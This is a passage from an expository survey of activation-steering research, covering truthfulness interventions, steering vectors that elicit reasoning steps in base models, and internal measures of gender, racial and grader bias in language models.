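| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% |
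| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA-7B with few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B with both | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% |

ITI became famous for doubling Alpaca's score. But on LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting beat ITI when both used the same number of questions, and combining them scored only two points higher than prompting alone.

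Raising truthfulness also made other measures worse. On Vicuna, the share of informative answers (the second column divided by the first) fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity. As the team increased α on LLaMA-7B, the model answered "I have no comment" more often. That answer counts as true, so the truthfulness score kept improving, while the combined score rose and then fell.

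With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B also improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. All three tests only required the model to rank a correct answer above wrong ones, so they could not show whether it had become more likely to decline to answer.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) later found the same trade-off in Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering more heads more strongly made the model more truthful but less informative. The paper describes a method that intervenes only on some answers and adapts the strength of the intervention.

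ITI also seems to help less with models that are already well trained. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried four strengths. The best gave 56% true and informative answers on 100 questions, compared with 58% without steering. This doesn't show that ITI does harm, because three unsteered runs on 100 questions ranged from 58% to 61%. Sun also didn't test strengths above α = 5, a third of the original setting. But the large gains of 2023 did not appear, while asking the model to reason before answering raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions. All these scores depend heavily on the judge. On the full set of questions, the unsteered model scored 61% with one language model as the judge and 39% with another.

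### Steering how a model reasons

Mathematics depends less on recalling facts than on taking the right steps in the right order. Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Developers have two main ways of making a reasoning model from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that ended in a correct answer. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

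In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues asked whether habits of reasoning correspond to directions. They studied models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. These models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, against 14.4 for ordinary chat models, and used a larger share of them to express uncertainty, test examples and backtrack (abandon one approach for another).

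The team had GPT-4o label these behaviours in the answers to 500 tasks. For each behaviour, they took the difference in mean activations between the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and the text as a whole. Adding this vector made three distilled models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, backtrack or express uncertainty more often on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The experiment measured how often the behaviours occurred, so it does not show whether more or less backtracking improves the answers.

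Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking direction. They ran reasoning written by the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model through both that model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and obtained a vector from each. The most effective vectors came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

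The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical directions. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues concluded that the distilled model uses a direction already present in the base model in a new way.

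They call their result an existence proof, and it has clear limits. They studied one pair of models and mostly measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which random noise also made somewhat more common. The direction was active through much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack. Even so, the experiment shows that a base model can represent something relevant to backtracking without being able to backtrack, at least under this kind of steering.

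### Sorting reasoning into a few categories

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a base model could reproduce the abilities of the reasoning model trained from it. If the base model already has the necessary skills but doesn't use them at the right moments, applying a few steering vectors at those moments should close most of the accuracy gap between the two models. If training added new skills, steering should fail to do so.

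They first needed a list of the skills, which they derived by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of each reasoning model. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features or more, but these had between 5 and 50, and at most three could be active at once. Unusually, each training example was an average of the activations over one sentence, because the team assumed that a sentence serves one to three functions in a chain of reasoning. They used about 430,000 sentences from responses to some 12,000 exam questions in many subjects. With so few features, an autoencoder has to group sentences by broad function and ignore finer differences in wording.

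A language model named each category after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group. Other language-model judges then scored each list on three criteria: whether they could recognise members of a category from its description, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. Scores improved with more categories, but the gains levelled off, and the team chose lists of 5 to 15. The list for the smallest reasoning model includes "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions", the last because the exam questions cover law.

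The categories were fairly stable. Across five training runs of one autoencoder from different random starting points, 93% of the features matched, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. For one model, a person also named the 15 categories without seeing the labels a language model had generated. Eight names matched those labels, six matched partly and one did not match. Where they differed, the person's name tended to describe the subject ("Calculate physical properties") and the language model's label the operation ("Applying Known Formulas").

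### Building the hybrid

The autoencoder's directions describe how sentences vary, but adding them may not cause the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a separate vector for each category inside the base model. They had the reasoning model answer 9,794 questions, ran the base model on the answers, and found every position where the base model's preferred next token differed from the one in the text. They then passed the reasoning model's activation at each of these positions through the autoencoder and assigned the position to the most active category.

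Let h be the base model's activation at such a position, c the category and t the token that the reasoning model wrote. Steering changes h to

h + a(h, c)v_c

where v_c is the vector for the category and a(h, c) is a strength that a small neural network calculates. As with other trained steering vectors, gradient descent adjusts the vectors, here together with the small network, to make t as likely as possible. Since all the positions in a category share one vector, the vector has to learn what they have in common. The team steered at a point about 37% of the way through the layers.

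The finished hybrid writes an answer to a new problem one token at a time:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks a category.
4. The base model, steered with that category's vector, then chooses the token.

The reasoning model thus indicates when to steer and towards what kind of step, but it does not generate the text. One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, then wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17.

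### Results for nine pairs of models

The experiment covered four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, ORZ for short), four distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B, whose developers used imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems; MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems; and 1,000 other problems from the collection behind MATH500. The recovered share of the gap is

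(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For ORZ-32B on MATH500, the recovery is (81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1), or about 60%. The accuracies and the share of steered tokens in the table are for MATH500. A negative recovery means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Recovered, MATH500 | Recovered, GSM8K | Recovered, other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
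|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 49.7% | 87.8% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 93.6% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% | −3.0% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% | −3.4% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
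| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18.3% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 29.1% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

On average, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering roughly 5 to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for distilled models. The four distilled models alone average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Recovery is far higher for the models trained by reinforcement learning however QwQ-32B is classified.

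The fairest comparison is between the three models with 32 billion parameters, which were all trained from the same base. The base solved about 61% of MATH500, and the trained models solved 96 to 98%. The hybrid solved 81.8% with the vectors for the model trained by reinforcement learning. With the vectors for the other two models, it solved only about 66%, although it steered nearly twice as many tokens.

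The hybrid recovered 76% of the gap on average, but less on harder problems. For the two smaller ORZ models, it recovered nearly all of the gap on both MATH sets, though training had improved the smallest one by only about ten points. For the two larger models, it recovered about half, so much of their gain from training remains unexplained.

Venhoff and colleagues then randomized parts of the hybrid to see which ones mattered, using ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 together. Choosing the category at random at each steered position reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions made the smaller model slightly worse than its base and recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one. The benefit depends on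 the vectors, the categories and, especially in the small model, the positions.

### Eliciting an ability or adding one

The researchers think reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to take steps that it already takes sometimes, because the training works on the model's own attempts and can only strengthen steps that appear in them. Distillation, in their view, changes the skills themselves, because the model copies a teacher whose steps it may never have taken. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, and the researchers suggest this is because a larger base model already has more of the teacher's skills.

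Ward and colleagues' result fits this account well. They studied the pair of models in the table's R1-Distill-8B row, where the hybrid recovered almost nothing. The base model had a direction related to backtracking but could not be steered into backtracking, as one would expect if distillation had built the rest of the skill.

The argument from the low scores is weaker than the one from the high scores. A failed reconstruction may mean that distillation added new skills or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the training found poor vectors. The distilled models may also need more categories, or steps that a single vector cannot produce.

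The high scores also need some caution. Training fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's words, and trained vectors can force outputs that correspond to no concept, as Subramani showed with random strings. But 5 to 15 vectors leave little room to store solutions, and the test problems were new. The choice of prompt may matter more. The base model's prompt was only "Answer the following question", while the reasoning models' prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. The team kept the base prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but a better prompt might have closed part of the gap without steering. In the smallest ORZ pair, about 30% of the steered tokens belonged to "Answer Declarations", so some of the gain may come from stating a final answer clearly.

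Experiments that swap tokens between models provide separate evidence about reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had a 32-billion-parameter base model solve problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but inserted a token from a model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing under 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. With tokens from a second, stronger trained model, replacing 7.8% was enough to raise accuracy from 8% to 44%. Inserting the base model's tokens into the trained models' solutions lowered the accuracy of both to about the base model's level.

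At the positions where the predictions differed most, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Supervised training, the method behind distillation, changed the predictions at far more positions. This agrees with the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found, although a larger change in predictions does not necessarily mean the model has learned a new skill. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also replaced a small share of tokens and so reached the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning.

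Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at about 4% of positions raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain.

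Copying the trained model's other habits by rule failed. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The word helps only where there is something to reconsider, which supports the view that much of what the model learns in training is timing.

Repeated attempts also suggest that the base model could already reach many of the solutions. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.6% at least once and the trained model 61.4%, although the trained model was much more likely to succeed on any single attempt. Such tests cannot rule out new abilities, because they don't detect solutions that would appear only after many more attempts.

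The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the general conclusion that base models "inherently possess these abilities" and learn through training when to activate them. The evidence supports this for much of what reinforcement learning does in mathematics, but far less for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues did not test subjects other than mathematics.

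### Can steering replace the training?

The hybrid is a way to study training, but it does not remove the need for it, because it requires the reasoning model at every token to detect disagreements and choose the category. Anyone who can run the hybrid can also run the reasoning model alone, which is simpler and was more accurate in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was the smallest pair, where the hybrid led by 0.7 percentage points. The reasoning model also supplied the text on which the vectors were trained, so steering did not achieve the 20-point improvement over the base model on MATH500 by itself. The token swaps have the same limitation, since they also run both models throughout.

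Steering without a second model can produce large gains when the model is known to have the ability already. Qwen3-8B has a mode for reasoning at length and a mode for answering directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the model's mean activation in direct mode from its mean activation in reasoning mode, then added the difference at a middle layer while the model was in direct mode. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 19% to 60%, compared with 74% in reasoning mode.

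The average answer grew from 2,800 to 15,800 tokens, and 24% of answers reached the length limit before finishing. A user would do better to switch on the reasoning mode. The experiment is still a clear case of elicitation, because the same weights produce both modes and the vector came from the model's own activations.

The team also trained the model by reinforcement learning in direct mode, which raised its accuracy from about 19% to 41%. They then had the trained model solve the problems again, but reset eight dimensions of its activations at almost every layer to their values from before training. These dimensions separate the two modes, and resetting them removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight other dimensions, chosen because activations vary most along them, removed 22%. Much of the gain thus came from an ability the model already had from earlier training. Whether training elicits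 or adds an ability depends partly on the starting model.

Other methods try to improve reasoning models by changing how often they take each kind of step. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes one such method, SEAL, which sorts paragraphs of a model's own reasoning by keywords. Paragraphs that begin with "Wait" count as reflection, those that begin with "Alternatively" as a change of approach, and most others as carrying out the solution. On problems of similar difficulty, wrong answers contained more reflection and more changes of approach than correct ones. SEAL therefore steers the model towards carrying out the solution. At every paragraph break, it adds the mean activation for paragraphs of that kind minus the mean for the other two kinds.

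SEAL steers models away from checking and backtracking, the same habits that set reasoning models apart from ordinary chat models. According to *RealControlBench* (2026), this shortens the reasoning and improves accuracy, though it is less certain that such gains carry over to new sets of problems. More reflection is evidently not always better, and a vector that helps a model that seldom checks its work could harm one that checks too much.

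## Measuring bias from a model's internal representations

Most tests for bias in language models compare the models' answers. A researcher might give a model two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", or check whether it classifies text about one group more accurately than text about another. Each kind of bias needs its own test set, and good test sets take a lot of work to make. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites RedditBias, a set of 12,000 examples that took three annotators with degrees and a doctoral student to label. A test set also covers only the stereotypes its makers thought to include. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided both problems in word embeddings by measuring the position of any occupation between "he" and "she" directly from the vectors. Several teams have since tried to do the same with the activations of modern models.

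Internal representations are also worth measuring because a model may retain an association that it has learned to keep out of its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) studied how several open-weight models represent a user's expertise. It found that gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted this representation even when tests of the models' answers detected no difference between groups.

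Researchers call bias in a model's representations intrinsic and bias in its applications extrinsic (*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, 2025). A measure of intrinsic bias is useful in practice only if it helps predict extrinsic bias.

### Finding a gender vector

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built a gender direction without human labels. The EMNLP conference later published the work as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*. The team started from sentences that ChatGPT had written around words with masculine or feminine associations. They asked each model which gender a sentence described and supplied the start of the answer, such as "The gender mentioned is", so that a gender word would usually come next. Each prompt x then gets a score:

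s(x) = P(female words | x) − P(male words | x)

The first term adds up the probabilities of next words such as "female", "she" and "woman", and the second does the same for their male counterparts. Prompts that score above 0.05 are labeled female, those below −0.05 male, and the rest neutral, so the labels come from the model's own predictions.

An ordinary difference in means would give every prompt in a group the same weight. Cyberey and colleagues weight each prompt by its score and measure its activation h(x) from the average activation of the neutral prompts, h₀. For the female group, this gives

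v_F = Σ s(x) (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

Suppose the group has two prompts, one with a score of 0.9 whose activation differs from the neutral average by (4, 0), and one with a score of 0.1 that differs by (0, 4). The plain average is (2, 2), but the weighted one is (3.6, 0.4), close to the prompt that the model finds more clearly female. The same formula gives v_M for the male group, and the gender vector is

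v = v_F / ‖v_F‖ − v_M / ‖v_M‖

Dividing by length keeps h₀ from cancelling out in the subtraction, so the neutral prompts affect the direction. It also makes the two genders contribute equally, even if one lies further from neutral.

This produces one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them without steering at every layer, the team checked whether each new prompt's projection onto the vector had the same sign as its score. For each layer, they squared the scores of the prompts with the wrong sign, divided the sum by the total number of prompts and took the square root. Mistakes on clearly gendered prompts therefore add more to the error than mistakes on ambiguous ones. If 16 of 1,600 prompts have the wrong sign and a score of 0.5 each, the error is √(16 × 0.25 / 1,600) = 0.05. The team chose the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers.

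### Results on eight models

The team measured how well the projection correlated with s(x) on new prompts, then tried to remove the bias by applying directional ablation to every token at the chosen layer. Their bias score is the root mean square of s(x), which is 0 if the model always assigns the two genders equal probability and 1 if it always assigns all the probability to one or the other.

| Model | Correlation, difference in means | Correlation, weighted vector | Bias before | Bias after, difference in means | Bias after, weighted vector |
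|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

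The weighted vector correlates at 0.85 or more with the output of every model. On average, ablating it lowers the bias score from 0.57 to 0.18, while ablating the difference in means lowers it only to 0.28. Weighting can help in cases like Qwen-7B, where the difference in means projected some sentences that the model associated with men onto the female side, so ablation corrected them in the wrong direction. Varying the threshold from 0.01 to 0.3 changed each model's final bias score by less than 0.05.

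Cyberey and colleagues consider the correlation a good indicator of how well steering will work, but their table only partly supports this. Steering removes half the bias from Llama-3.1-8B, which has one of the two highest correlations (0.98), and two thirds from Llama-2-13B, which has the lowest. One possible reason is that a correlation does not depend on where zero lies, so it can be high even when the neutral level is far from zero, which is the problem affine editing corrects.

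The high correlations are also less surprising because the team recorded each activation at the last token of the prompt, in a late layer, when the model was about to name a gender. At the end of the network, a single direction determines the relative odds of two words, so a vector from a few layers earlier should predict the answer well, whether or not it captures gender in the wider sense.

A larger problem is that the bias score also rises when a model correctly reports a stated gender, such as by answering "female" after reading "she". Most of the original sentences stated the person's gender, and the team replaced the gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the data. Lowering Mistral-Nemo's score from 0.65 to 0.02 must therefore have removed much of its ability to report a stated gender, along with any tendency to guess one from stereotypes. The results show strong control over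 the model's use of gender in this task, but they don't show how much unfairness there was to begin with.

### Other tasks, and race

Better evidence about stereotypes comes from tasks whose prompts do not state a gender. In one, the model fills in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." The team tested Qwen-1.8B on 1,200 of these sentences, using the vector from the original sentences. Ablating the vector made a neutral pronoun the most likely choice on average, with "he" and "she" less likely and about equal. Adding the vector back in either direction raised the probability of the corresponding pronoun.

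In another task, the model was given a person's first name and industry and had to state their job. Without steering, the largest gaps between feminine and masculine names were for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Ablation narrowed most of these gaps considerably. In the projections, feminine names fell on the positive side, masculine names on the negative side, and neutral names nearest the middle. This is the clearest sign in the study that the vector can pick up a gender that the model infers. But the job-title results come from Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of the eight models, and the researchers describe their findings on transfer as initial.

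In longer samples from the same model, other traits changed along with gender. The unsteered model described a man called Robert as an engineer. Strong steering towards the female side turned him into a woman who worked in marketing at a fashion company. The unsteered model described a woman called Tiffany as a devoted partner and mother. When the team removed the projection, the model described Tiffany as a muscular professional athlete with broad shoulders. These are single samples, but the second again suggests that a projection of zero is not necessarily neutral.

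For race, the team used English dialects instead of gendered sentences. They took tweets in African American Language with human translations into White Mainstream English, along with instructions machine-translated from White Mainstream English into African American Language, and asked the models to guess the writer's race. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, the projections again correlated strongly with the answers, and ablation made "white" and "black" about equally likely. The method thus works for a second attribute and a subtler cue. The team did not test whether the models treat speakers of the two dialects differently in other tasks, where guessing race could cause harm.

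Measuring bias along a single direction can also miss bias against a combination of traits, as Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model may look fair on gender and fair on race but still disadvantage Black women.

### BiasLens

The gender vector still needs a collection of sentences about the attribute in question. BiasLens, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, aims to measure the association between any concepts that a user can name. It takes a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female", and tests whether the target is closer to one reference than to the other. The procedure has three steps:

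1. For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about it. Contrasting them with 150 random sentences from the web gives one CAV per layer.
2. The model reads a short prompt, such as "Identified as", once normally and once with steering. The steering adds the concept's CAV at each layer in steps until that layer's classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder then converts the final layer's activation from each run into a list of feature amounts. After scaling both lists to a common size, the method subtracts the unsteered list from the steered one. The difference, C, represents the concept.
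3. The bias score compares the target's cosine similarity with each of the two references:

bias = | cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2) |

To use invented numbers, suppose the autoencoder has only three features, and that C is (1, 2, 2) for "doctor", (2, 1, 2) for "male" and (2, 2, −1) for "female". All three vectors have length 3. The cosine similarity of "doctor" and "male" is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89, that of "doctor" and "female" is (2 + 4 − 2) / 9 = 0.44, and the bias score is 0.44. The score would be the same if "male" and "female" swapped vectors, so it measures how much the two associations differ but doesn't show which group the model associates more with doctors.

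The method uses an autoencoder because a CAV is hard to interpret on its own. In a demonstration with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the team steered a prompt about a visit to a theatre towards "food". None of the active features concerned food before steering, and about 15% did afterwards. In another example, steering towards "music" activated music features although the model's text never mentioned music. This makes the method more sensitive than checking the output, but less relevant if one's purpose is to study only what the model writes.

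The main advantage of this method is speed. Generating the 450 sentences for three concepts takes a few minutes and training the classifiers takes seconds, whereas Gao and colleagues estimate that annotating a conventional test set takes 1,000 to 2,000 minutes.

### Does BiasLens agree with other measures?

The abstract reports "strong agreement" with traditional metrics and a Spearman correlation above 0.85. This kind of correlation compares rankings. It is 1 when two measures put the same items in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The full results are far more mixed:

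| Measure compared with BiasLens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SEAT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity test | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Only four of the 18 correlations exceed 0.85. The first four measures come from the models' behaviour when they classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative. The F1 difference is the gap in F1 score, a measure of accuracy, between positive and negative reviews. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in how often the model recognises positive reviews between those that mention a concept, such as food, and those that do not.

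Each of these correlations rests on just six concepts. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. The −0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B passes that test as comfortably as the 0.94s do. The scores behind it show an almost complete reversal:

| Concept | BiasLens | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.440 | 0.008 |
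| Food | 0.249 | 0.010 |
| Price | 0.242 | 0.029 |
| Acting | 0.129 | 0.051 |
| Comedy | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Music | 0.020 | 0.134 |

The behavioural measures are part of the problem, and they also disagree with one another. The individual fairness measure, for example, records how much the model's output changes when a word like "bland" replaces "delicious". A model that handles reviews well should produce different output for the two words, so a high value may be a sign of competence. More importantly, these comparisons involve no social groups. They test whether concepts such as food and acting lean towards positive or negative sentiment, so agreement in these comparisons is weak evidence about gender or racial bias.

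For gender, Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with two other intrinsic measures across 40 occupations. SEAT measures how much closer sentences about an occupation lie to sentences about men than to sentences about women. The perplexity test checks whether the model predicts a text better with one gender than with the other. The correlations with SEAT were fairly high, at 0.79 and 0.73 on the Gemma models, but they include only occupations with a statistically significant SEAT result. The significance test was one-sided, so it could detect associations with men but not with women. On Gemma 2 2B, this left 15 occupations, including mechanic, carpenter and sheriff, and excluded nurse, receptionist and housekeeper.

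The excluded occupations fit less well. "Receptionist" has the strongest SEAT association of all 40 on that model, 1.19 toward women, but its BiasLens score of 0.27 is near the middle of the range. "Construction worker" has the highest BiasLens score, 0.33, but almost no SEAT association.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 39 of the 40 occupations have a BiasLens score of either 0.0000 or 0.0039. The second number is 1/256, the gap between neighbouring values in a common low-precision number format, so these scores probably reflect little more than rounding. They don't show that the model has no gender associations, since SEAT and the perplexity test both detected some.

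The steering prompt is another source of variation. Gao and colleagues used one prompt per experiment, chosen partly because steering had a noticeable effect on it. For occupations, the prompt was "Identified as" on one model, "Commonly seen as" on another and "They're often viewed" on the third, so a difference between two models' scores may come from the wording. The researchers suggest averaging over many prompts in future.

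### From an association to a decision

A model needs some representation of gender to understand a sentence with "she" in it. It may also learn from its training text to associate doctors with men, and still treat a female doctor no differently. A decision is unfair only if the model uses the association where it should not and somebody is worse off as a result. Cyberey and colleagues likewise write that gender bias in their sense "may or may not lead to undesirable outcomes".

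The BiasLens abstract is less careful, stating that a patient's insurance status can cause a model to produce biased diagnostic assessments. In the experiment behind this claim, the team used a prompt about a doctor diagnosing a patient and compared the vectors for public and private insurance with those for medical concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, the score for "surgery" was 0.113 with the insurance references and 0.030 with "white" and "black" as references. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a closer link between surgery and "insured patients", but both reference groups have insurance, and the score doesn't show which group a concept is closer to. The team did not compare the model's diagnoses for the two groups, though the result is a reason to do so.

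Earlier research gives little reason to assume that bias measured inside a model predicts bias in its output. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of intrinsic and application-level measures across hundreds of trained models, which found no correlation that held across settings. However, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that much of the older evidence concerned static word embeddings and tasks unlike those of current models. It also reports stronger associations in some newer work on prompted models and on tasks such as summarisation.

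The choice of measures may explain some of the disagreement. If researchers measure intrinsic bias by the similarity between vectors and extrinsic bias by error rates, a weak correlation could mean that the two kinds of bias are unrelated or only that the measures do not match. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metric for both and found that biases in pre-trained models can carry over to later tasks. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) also reports that a measure of changes in representations correlates with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

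Test sentences can also make bias look easier to detect than it is. Intrinsic tests often use pairs of sentences that differ only in a marker such as a pronoun. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear probes reach an AUC of 1.0 on such pairs, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where the signal is much fainter. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A direction that works perfectly on matched pairs may therefore be a poor guide to bias in the text a deployed model processes.

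Intervening on a model's representations tests their effect on decisions more directly than measuring correlations does. Fuentes and Mueller derived steering vectors for a user's expertise and showed that moving activations along them changed the models' behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task. A user's gender and race also shift activations along these vectors, so the association could plausibly lead to unfair outcomes. But ordinary tests had found no disparity in some of these models. The shifts caused by gender and race may be too small to affect those tests, or may matter only in situations the tests don't cover.

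Internal scores are thus best suited to choosing what to test. A high score can point to an association that no existing benchmark covers, which researchers can then test by examining the model's actual decisions, as Karvonen and Marks did with hiring. BiasLens fell to zero so easily on Llama that a low score should not be taken to show that a model is unbiased. Behavioural benchmarks also have faults, but they do measure something the model does.

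### Scoring bias in models that grade answers

The link to behaviour is easier to establish when the behaviour is a number, such as a grade. Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, either to compare models or to supply rewards in training. These judges respond to cues unrelated to an answer's quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, collected answers to 4,500 questions and made versions that differed only in such cues. For example, they added statements that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, that it came from GPT-2, or that an extremist had written it. Seven judges then graded the answers from 1 to 10.

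Unfavourable cues lowered the average score for every judge, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, while favourable cues had much less effect. Negative reviews had the largest effect on Llama-3.1-8B, cutting its average score from 5.84 to 4.28, but favourable reviews also lowered it, to 5.38. A statement that someone had carefully revised the answer was the only favourable cue that clearly raised scores.

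To find directions for these biases in three of the judges, the team subtracted the activation for each original answer from the activation for its altered version. They kept only the pairs in which the score had moved by at least two points, so the resulting vector is linked to behaviour from the start, unlike a BiasLens score. When they added the vector to the activations for unaltered answers, the judge lowered their scores as though the cue were present. Subtracting it from the activations for altered answers brought the scores back close to their original level. Random vectors of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect.

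Because Xu and colleagues selected pairs by their change in score, the vectors might just represent "give a lower grade". They tested this by steering with the vector for a different bias. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching vector, but still about 3 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. Each vector therefore seems to combine something specific to its cue with something shared by several cues. They claim only that moving activations along these directions is enough to change the scores, and leave open whether the judges normally produce biased scores this way.

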